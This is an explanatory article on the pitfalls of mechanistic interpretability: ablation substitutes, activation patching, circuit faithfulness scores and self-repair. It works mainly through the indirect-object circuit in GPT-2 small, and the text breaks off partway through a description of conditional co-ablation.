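# How interpretability reaches wrong conclusions despite full access to a model's activations

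## What full access to a network shows and what must be inferred

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers write the training procedure that sets the weights, but not the weights themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, likens the weights to a compiled program that the researcher has to reverse engineer.

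Interpretability researchers have far better access to their subject than neuroscientists have to a brain. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages: the response of every neuron to as many inputs as one likes, no recording noise, the strength of every connection, easy deletion of any part, and identical copies for every laboratory. Olah thought a patient reader could sometimes read algorithms directly from the weights. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording started from much the same facts but were more pessimistic. They wrote that they had a complete description of their networks and still could not say how one of them tells a cat from a dog. They attributed this to how long an explanation of a network may have to be. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although the game can go 255,168 ways. Nobody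 has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, and a network that plays Go well may not have a short description.

Both views could be right about different parts of a network. Either way, researchers can read the network's exact values, but those values have no labels, so any claim about what they do is an inference.

### From text to prediction

The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the intermediate steps, and Barez and colleagues still follow its description.

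The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. From then on it keeps one running list for each token position, the residual stream, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The model's layers act on this stream in turn. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then

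$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition. Since layers only ever add, the final stream equals the original embedding plus everything that every layer wrote. This is why researchers can speak of one part's "contribution" to an answer.

The attention part consists of several attention heads working side by side, and heads are the only components that carry information from one token position to another. At the current position a head computes a list of numbers called a query. At that position and each earlier one it computes a key and a value. How well the query matches each key determines the attention weights, which sum to one:

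$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

The head then mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds the product to the current position's stream. Separate matrices determine where a head reads from and what it writes, so a researcher can study either one alone.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position independently. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The outputs of $\sigma$ are the activations of the block's neurons, one per neuron.

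After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If one token's logit is $d$ higher than another's, the first token is $e^d$ times as likely as the second.

A researcher can print any of these numbers, or pause the calculation, overwrite a number and let the rest run. Ablation overwrites a component's activation with a replacement value to remove the component's contribution. Activation patching overwrites it with the value the same component had on a different input. Apart from rounding, these measurements are exact, and anyone who repeats them on the same model and input will get the same result.

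Knowing an activation's exact value does not tell us what it represents. Elhage and colleagues point out that we could rotate the residual stream's coordinates, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. The two-hundredth number in the stream therefore need not represent anything, even if we know it to many decimal places.

### Who gets the drink

Much of what follows uses a small grammatical task as its example. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items, and measured the logit difference (the correct name's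 logit minus the other name's). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

Even the claim that the model can do the task depends on how its performance is measured. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task. The most likely reason for the gap is stricter scoring, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank a third word above both.

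Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. They attributed these steps to a circuit of 26 attention heads, a circuit being a small set of components said to carry out a task. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, which other researchers had already described as completing repeated patterns, supply a similar signal. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces later heads' attention to "John". Three name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name towards the output. Researchers label heads by layer and then by position within the layer, counting from zero, and the name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, have the opposite effect,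 and Wang and colleagues only speculate about why.

Three measurements support the claim that head 9.9 "moves the name". The name movers' attention weight on "Mary" averaged 0.59. Wang and colleagues also ran names through each head's value and output matrices, simulating perfect attention to the name. For the name movers, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they replaced a name mover's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence about three unrelated people, the logit difference fell sharply.

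That is good support, better than most claims of this kind get. But the measurements cover only sentences from 15 templates, while "moves the name" sounds like a description of what the head does on any text. The induction heads show how such a label can mislead, since their output in this circuit points to where "John" first appeared, which isn't the job researchers had named them for. Wang and colleagues also say they could not explain, among other things, why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do or what the MLP blocks contribute. The model could not do the task at all once they removed every MLP block after the first.

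The claim that a model represents truth requires more inference. A researcher typically collects true and false statements, records the model's activations on them, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The probe's accuracy measures only how well that classifier separates those statements using those activations. To conclude that the model represents truth, the researcher must also assume that the two groups don't differ in some other way, such as how familiar the sentences sound, and that later layers use what the probe found.

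### A machine with a known design

Such inferences are hard to check for GPT-2 because nobody fully knows how it works. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) avoided this problem by studying the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It was the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of the Atari video game console. Jonas and Kording used a full reconstruction of its wiring to simulate all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record and alter any part of the simulated chip, and they analyzed it with methods neuroscientists use to study brains.

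In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 others stopped two, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. A researcher who did not know the chip might well conclude that a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong was specific to that game. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding, that are not specific to any game. They disabled each transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, so even here deleting a part meant choosing a value to replace it.

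Their other analyses did little better. Some transistors switched at rates that tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as cells in the visual system respond to features of an image, but the transistors they examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. A method that reduced the recordings to six signals correctly recovered the chip's clock and its read-write line. It missed what a student of computer architecture would want to know, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, passes numbers through an arithmetic unit and stores the result.

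The study is relevant to neural networks because neuroscience and interpretability share tools. The Transmitter's *Trading places* says mechanistic interpretability is explicitly connected to neuroscience and describes it as a sort of wiring-diagram research on artificial systems. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* concludes more generally from the lesion result that damage in one place changes activity in distant places. Researchers who delete every part one at a time can therefore still confuse a part's own contribution with the reactions of the rest.

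The study shows that researchers can record everything in a system, intervene on it without limit, and still fail to understand it, but it doesn't show that this failure is inevitable or even common. Jonas and Kording used what they call "classic" tools and observed the processor only while it started up whole games, which involves many operations at once. They say that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single operation. The indirect-object task comes fairly close to that condition because it tests one narrow skill and uses comparison sentences that keep the grammar but change the names.

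The network is also more redundant than the chip, which makes it harder to interpret. About 44% of the chip's transistors were indispensable to all three games, but deleting all three name movers from GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads take over. Judging by that number alone, one would conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

### Four ways a claim can fail

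In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from that study and sorts interpretability's mistakes into four kinds.

The salmon is a case of estimation error. The analysts tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Similarly, if each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is tested against a 5% threshold, about seven should pass even if none has anything to do with the question. Estimation error also covers results that change with the sample or the random starting point. More data and standard statistics both help.

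More data cannot fix an explanation that has the wrong form, a problem the paper calls misspecification. For example, a straight line fitted to a year of daily temperatures becomes more precise with more thermometers, but it still does not show the rise and fall around summer. An explanation that allows only straight directions in activation space would fail in the same way if the model stored the property along a curve. The poor fit is at least a warning sign, because it persists however carefully one measures.

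With non-identifiability, the researcher gets no such warning. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, and the researcher reports whichever one the method returned. Suppose a café receipt shows only a total of seven euros for a coffee and a cake. The coffee may cost three euros and the cake four, or the other way round. More receipts for the same order won't settle it, but a receipt for two coffees and a cake would. Something similar happened with the indirect-object circuit. Run alone, the 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, while a version without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1. On that measure, the smaller circuit looks at least as good. Wang and colleagues distinguished the two only by testing how each behaves when more heads are removed.

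*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems and argues that the most common interpretability tasks suffer from it. The paper grants that one true algorithm could exist inside the network even if present methods cannot single it out, but argues that anyone who believes in such an algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

In the remaining kind of failure, a researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another. Even an accurate count of the books on someone's shelves, for instance, is poor evidence of how much they read. In the paper's example, a researcher uses a probe to decode a concept from a network's activations and reports this as evidence that the network computes the concept. Often the information was already present in the token embeddings, before the first layer. Running the same probe on a network with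 random weights, a control discussed in a later section, can expose this.

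## What to put in place of a deleted component

Wang and colleagues tested the name movers by replacing those heads' contributions with the ones they make on a sentence about three unrelated people. A component can't be removed from a transformer without substituting some value for it, because the residual stream is a sum that every later layer takes as input. Even skipping a head's addition is the same as adding zero. A deletion experiment therefore compares the component's own value with a substitute that the researcher chooses.

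### The usual substitutes

Let $a(x)$ be a component's activation on prompt $x$, and let $M(x; a)$ be the model's output when a researcher overwrites that activation with $a$. Li and Janson show in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) that common ablation methods differ only in the value of $a$.

| Method | Replacement for $a(x)$ | What it deletes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Everything the component wrote | Nothing |
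| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X'}[a(X')]$ | Differences between prompts | The average level |
| Resample | $a(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random | The link to the current prompt | A realistic value, with another prompt's information in it |
| Counterfactual | $a(\pi(x))$, with $\pi(x)$ an edited copy of $x$ | Whatever the edit changed | Whatever the two prompts share |
| Gaussian noise | $a(x)+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ | Some of the information, more as $\sigma$ grows | The rest |
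| Optimal | $a^*$, the least harmful constant | All information about the current prompt | Whatever one constant can supply |

The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(X;a),\,M(X)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the full model's. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. With Gaussian noise, researchers often leave the component itself alone, add the noise to the embeddings of a few key words and let the damage spread from there.

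Mean and resample ablation also depend on which prompts supply the replacement. If the prompts are all sentences about one person giving something to another, the average activation still carries the information that a name should come next, whereas an average over random web pages would not.

Suppose a component writes a value $x$ that is 4 on one kind of prompt and 6 on another, equally often, and a later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3)$, which is $x-3$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit normally outputs 1 or 3. Mean ablation sets $x$ to 5, so the unit always outputs 2. This removes the signal that distinguished the two kinds of prompt but keeps the usual level. Zero ablation sets $x$ to 0, so the unit outputs 0, which it never does on an ordinary prompt. Suppose also that a second unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-u)$, where $u$ is the first unit's output. The second unit normally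 outputs 0, because $u$ never falls below 1, but under zero ablation it outputs 1. Anything downstream may then go wrong for reasons unrelated to the lost signal.

Resampling writes 4 or 6 at random, so half the time the later unit responds as if to the other kind of prompt. The optimal constant, which minimizes squared error at that unit's output, is 5, the same as the mean. The two differ when the ReLU sets a negative input to 0. If the component wrote 2 or 6, the unit would output 0 or 3. The best constant output would be 1.5, which requires a replacement value of 4.5, while the mean of 4 gives an output of 1.

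### How often the choice matters

Real heads can have a large constant output too. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) relays an argument from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that if a head adds 100 to the residual stream on every prompt, zeroing it may wreck the model even though its output doesn't depend on the input. The first layer of the paper's own small transformer seemed to be of this type. Replacing the layer's output with its mean over 1,000 samples raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

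In another case, the finding depended on the choice of substitute. The web post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a search in Google's Gemma-2-2B for the attention head that drives one learned feature, a direction in activation space that responds to repeated words. Over 2,000 test sequences, zeroing head 3 of layer 12 cut the feature's activation by 57%. The author had half drafted a write-up of this one-head circuit before trying mean ablation, which raised the activation by 7%. Ablating head 6 lowered a different feature by about 30% under both methods, which makes that link more believable. These results come from one layer of one model, and the author warns against relying on the exact effect sizes.

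In other studies, the choice of replacement made little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B with zeros lowered its score on grade-school mathematics by 40.6%, and replacing them with means lowered it by 36.3%. That difference was smaller than the variation between runs. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that let a model pick up "off-by-one" addition from examples. Whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a prompt-specific value, the model always gave the ordinary sum instead of the off-by-one answer.

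Part of the reason may be that zero and the mean are often nearly the same substitute. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that most of the individual numbers inside attention heads cluster around zero. They overwrote a random half of these numbers in the language model Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 51% with each number's most common value, 50% with means and 48% with zeros. It fell to between 18% and 27% with values from random text. No substitute was best in every case, and zero and the mean tied in an image model.

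Zeroing is most likely to cause trouble for the minority of components whose average activation is far from zero, which a researcher can find by printing the averages. Zeroing can also make circuits larger. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that preserving performance required keeping more components when the rest were zeroed than when they were replaced with their means.

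### Corrupting the prompt instead

Many studies corrupt the prompt instead of choosing a replacement value directly. They run the model on the corrupted prompt, then restore one component's clean activation to see whether the right answer comes back. The choice of corruption determines the substitute activations, so it also affects the result.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two kinds of corruption. One adds strong Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda tested both on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, in line with an influential earlier claim about where the model recalls facts.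 With replaced words the peak barely stood out, and the noise peak was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together.

They repeated the comparison on the indirect-object task with 500 prompts, corrupting the second "John" and restoring one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average across heads. They detected different heads with the two corruptions. With noise, head 0.10 even appeared harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by flagging the repeated name.

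The name movers' attention suggests why. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Replacing a word changes which name is correct, but the heads still attend to the correct one. With noise, they split their attention 0.26 to 0.21 between the two names. When Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads, the logit difference recovered fully after word replacement (1.04, where 1 is the clean value) but only halfway after noise (0.49). They call this evidence tentative, and they don't dismiss noise results as illusions, because word replacement gave the sharper peaks on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

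The choice of metric also affects which components seem important. Word replacement had already reduced the correct name's probability to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring head 11.10, a negative name mover, lowered it by 0.022, which was below the detection threshold of about 0.027. Logit difference can fall below zero, and it did reveal the head. The choice of metric also changed where factual recall seemed to happen. The last token of the subject's name had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

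Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words in the prompt and measuring the effect by logit difference. The results still depend on which words are replaced. The two researchers found all three name movers with almost every method when they replaced the first two names, but missed most of them when they replaced the second "John".

### Restoring an activation and corrupting one

Zhang and Nanda only restored clean activations, which shows whether a component is enough to bring the answer back. A researcher can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the component is necessary for the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the difference with two small circuits.

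Two circuits can contain the same components, A and B, but combine them differently. In the first, the answer requires both. Restoring only one of them in a corrupted run doesn't bring the answer back, because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the answer. In the second circuit, either one is enough. Restoring A or B therefore brings the answer back, and corrupting just one of them changes nothing because the other still works. GPT-2's name mover heads are closer to the second case, since backup heads take over when the name movers are deleted.

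Restoring also favours late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. A researcher who ran only this test would report a one-neuron mechanism. Corrupting parts of the clean run also reveals the roles of the head and both words.

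Patching activations between two prompts, in either direction, does not detect components that do the same thing on both. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks about Joe Biden, the components that recognise a politician, or that specify that the answer is a country, have the same activations on both prompts, so patching them changes nothing and they look irrelevant.

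### How an 87% score moves

Testing a whole circuit takes many substitutes at once, because the researcher replaces everything outside it. The usual score for the indirect-object circuit is the share of the full model's logit difference that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 100\% \times \frac{d_{\text{circuit}}}{d_{\text{full}}},$$

where $d_{\text{full}}$ is the logit difference of the full model and $d_{\text{circuit}}$ that of the model with only the circuit intact. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads scored 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit again while varying the test. Besides the replacement value, a researcher has to decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, at which token positions, whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one,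 and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found seven different combinations.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular token positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at those positions, which fits the hypothesis better, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores were lower with resampling than with means, and lower when they ablated at every token position instead of particular ones. Other combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit prefers the wrong name. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean.

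The circuit's score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Averaging first gives $1.5/2.25$, or 67%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first; dividing first gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

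Changing the substitute can also reduce a circuit's score to zero. According to the web post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a circuit in another model, Pythia 2.8B, could name the sport that famous athletes play when mean ablation replaced everything outside the circuit, but its accuracy fell to zero under resampling. The researchers who found the circuit had not been trying to find all of it, according to the post.

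### Averages over prompts

The 87% is an average, and few individual prompts score close to it. Miller and colleagues found that scores for single prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Prompts that mention the subject first ("When John and Mary...") scored consistently higher than those that mention the other name first.

An ablation's average effect can have the opposite sign from its effect on many individual prompts. If an ablation lowers the logit difference by 3 on 60% of prompts and raises it by 2 on the rest, the average is a drop of 1, and a researcher may report that the component supports the task. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two cases where averages misled in this way. In one, a learned feature seemed important for the whole indirect-object task but was active only on prompts that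 mention the subject first. The other involved steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in one direction. The vectors shifted average behaviour on questions about gun rights smoothly as intended, but they moved a significant fraction of the individual examples the wrong way.

The note's author recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. High variance doesn't show its own cause, but the author warns that dropping prompts until the variance shrinks would come close to fishing for a result. Splitting the prompts by a property chosen in advance, such as the order of the names, is safer.

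### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson try to remove the researcher's choice of substitute by asking how well the model could have done without the component. A replacement deletes information about the prompt and can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Every constant deletes all the prompt-specific information, so they argue that if one constant does less damage than another, the difference must come from spoofing. The constant that does the least damage therefore keeps spoofing to a minimum. Random substitutes that ignore the prompt cannot do better, because their average damage is never lower than that of the best constant.

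On the indirect-object task, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP block did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeroing. If the argument is right, nearly nine tenths of the harm from zeroing a typical component came from the zero value itself. Optimal ablation also ranked components much as counterfactual ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zeroing.

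Optimal ablation also changes how Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit compares with circuits found by automatic search. Under the other methods, the searches found smaller circuits with about 85% less error, which makes the hand-built circuit look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. For factual recall, Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with an optimal constant instead of adding noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the noise method recovered at most 20.2% for any five attention layers at that position.

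However, gradient descent fits the constant to the task, so the constant can supply whatever the task's prompts have in common, and testing a circuit means fitting many constants together. A good score shows that fixed values can replace the components outside the circuit on those prompts, not that those components do nothing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It divides a model's weights into small parts and requires the output to stay about the same when the supposedly unimportant parts are weakened by any amount, in any combination. Trying every combination would take too long, so the method samples some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ones.

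### Matching the substitute to the claim

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) defend zero ablation in *Thinking Sparks!*, where they study what happens to a reasoning model when a group of heads is completely off. They split a head's output into a usual level and a deviation, $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Mean ablation removes only $\delta$, while zeroing removes both, as their question required. They also doubted that a sensible mean exists for open-ended mathematics problems, which differ in length, subject and stage of reasoning. In a pilot, mean-ablating either five "reasoning" heads or five heads from the original model's circuit lowered a competition score from about 60 to about 50.

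That pilot is weak support, since the two groups may matter equally. But Park and colleagues treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal, not as a faithful measure of what the heads compute. Zeroing also needs a control for general damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zeroed circuits in five models and compared each circuit with a random set of components of the same number and type. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with means instead of zeros.

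When a claim is about one step of a task, the replacement should keep the component's usual activation level. For the indirect-object circuit, Miller and colleagues recommend zeros if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and means if it only has to pick the right name once a name is due. They show that the choice of replacement can change the circuit, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One connection carries only each token's position, which is the same for every prompt. Resampling leaves that information unchanged and zeroing destroys it, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under zeroing. An earlier study had given three automatic circuit finders lower scores for missing such connections, but the finders used resampling while the reference circuit was based on zeroing. All three scored perfectly against a reference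 circuit based on resampling.

Resampling suits the stronger claim that a component's variation makes no difference, because it keeps the variation but breaks its link to the prompt. It is also a harder test to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used mean activations instead, after early tests in which its circuits did much worse under a resampling-based standard. The paper argues that the loss in faithfulness is "not so bad", but acknowledges that its circuits are far from maximally faithful.

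## Deletion tests when other components compensate

The result of a deletion test also depends on how the rest of the network reacts. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads take over when researchers delete the name mover heads. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and it can occur whatever value they substitute for the deleted component's output.

### Direct effect, total effect and the gap between them

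Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a normalisation factor $S$, which is proportional to the stream's size. As long as $S$ stays fixed, the logit of the correct next token is a sum with one term per component, plus a constant. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call each term the component's direct effect:

$$\mathrm{DE}_i = \frac{w \cdot C_i}{S},$$

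where $C_i$ is what component $i$ adds to the stream and $w$ is the direction that raises the correct token's logit. A researcher can compute a direct effect without deleting anything. The total effect is the change in the logit when the researcher ablates the component and lets everything downstream respond. Self-repair is the difference between the change that actually occurs and the change the component's own term would have produced:

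$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating it removes that term, so $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is $-0.5$. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. If the logit falls by 0.8, self-repair is $-0.3$, which Rushing and Nanda regard as damage to later components.

When self-repair is complete, the total effect is zero no matter how large the direct effect was. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *The Hydra Effect* with two toy models whose output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is a copy of the input $u$. In the first model, $f = -x$, so $f$ cancels $x$ and the output is always 0. In the second, $f$ is 0 while $x$ is intact and $u$ once $x$ is deleted, so the output is always $u$. Deleting $x$ therefore changes neither model's output, even though $x$ supplied the whole output of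 the second model and its contribution to the first was cancelled. The formula above gives complete self-repair in both cases.

### The name movers and their backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this compensation on the indirect-object task, using prompts from a single template. Zeroing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, even though their direct effects had added up to 2.52. The combined direct effect of eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

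Gong and colleagues attribute the compensation to the backup heads, but their figures show that the other 133 heads contributed about as much. The combined direct effect of those 133 heads rose by 1.17, from $-0.77$ to $+0.39$, compared with a rise of 1.11 for the backup heads. The 133 include the two negative name movers, which normally make the correct name less likely.

Deleting the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. If the heads worked independently, that ratio would be 1. Testing heads one at a time underestimates the importance of the name movers because the backups make up for their loss. It also misses the backups, which matter little while the name movers work. When Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by the effect of deleting each one alone, none of the eight backups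 was in the top 20.

### Other models and ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in the language model Chinchilla 7B. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they computed the direct effect on the model's top answer, then measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since a deletion removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. It was smaller for most layers and prompts.

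*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* gives examples in which deleting one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute much more to the logit of the model's top answer. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less after the deletion. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

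Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, had caused GPT-2 to develop backup components. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained without dropout. They say this disproves the suspicion, but it only shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, which may still have contributed in GPT-2. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, so a network benefits from tolerating their loss.

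Rushing and Nanda deleted single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of a narrow task. In Pythia-1B, they deleted each head in turn and measured the effect on a million tokens of the kind of text the model was trained on. For many heads, the correct token's logit fell by less than the head's direct effect, so self-repair also occurs outside factual recall and sentences about Mary and John. The repair was usually incomplete and varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens, the logit rose after the deletion. For one head with sizeable direct effects in the smaller Pythia-410M, they saw no clear relation between its direct effect on a token and the damage from deleting it.

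When repair is incomplete, deletion tests can still help researchers find a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head can lose much of its measured effect and still stand out. Rushing and Nanda expect errors mainly among borderline components, but they warn that repair may be complete on some narrow tasks, and it is nearly complete on the indirect-object task.

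### Where the compensation comes from

Some self-repair involves no other component at all. In Pythia-1B the attention heads and the MLP block of a layer run side by side, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for such heads. Deleting a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and all the remaining logits grow. For a last-layer head they derive

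$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $+0.2$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. This looks like repair of more than a third of the head's effect, but the model has only rescaled what was left.

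On average across many layers and models, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. This figure is rough, and Rushing and Nanda call it a directional result. They measured only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, and limited the share on each token to between 0% and 100% to keep a few extreme values from dominating the average. They also found that zeroing tends to shrink the stream more than other substitutes do, and recommend either avoiding it or holding the normalisation factor fixed during the test.

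Other self-repair comes from components that normally work against the deleted one. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts $0.7x$. Together they add $0.3x$. Deleting the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda found neurons of this kind in several models. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer often made up for a tenth or more of a deleted head's direct effect. But they chose the most helpful neuron on each token after seeing the results, which tends to inflate that figure, and many other neurons shifted slightly in both directions. Which neurons helped most also varied with the text. For one head of Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

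Attention heads can oppose earlier components in the same way. McDougall and colleagues attributed part of the self-repair in the indirect-object circuit to what they call copy suppression. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, lowers the logit of whatever token the model is currently predicting. When the name movers have made "Mary" the leading candidate, head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary". Without the name movers, there is less of a prediction to suppress, so the head lowers it less.

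In all these cases, nothing takes over the deleted head's job. Rushing and Nanda also discuss a hypothesis in which a later head does. Many layers may each improve a running guess at the next token, with an early component leaving a signal that a name needs copying. The first capable head copies the name and marks the task as done. If a researcher deletes that head, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. In support, they report that the backup heads copy names on some ordinary text with nothing deleted, and that they start doing so on the indirect-object task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, induction heads don't seem to have backups, though Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal.

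### Deleting every candidate twice

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, looks for components that become important only after others are gone.

1. The researcher supplies a set of components already known to matter, in this case the three name movers.
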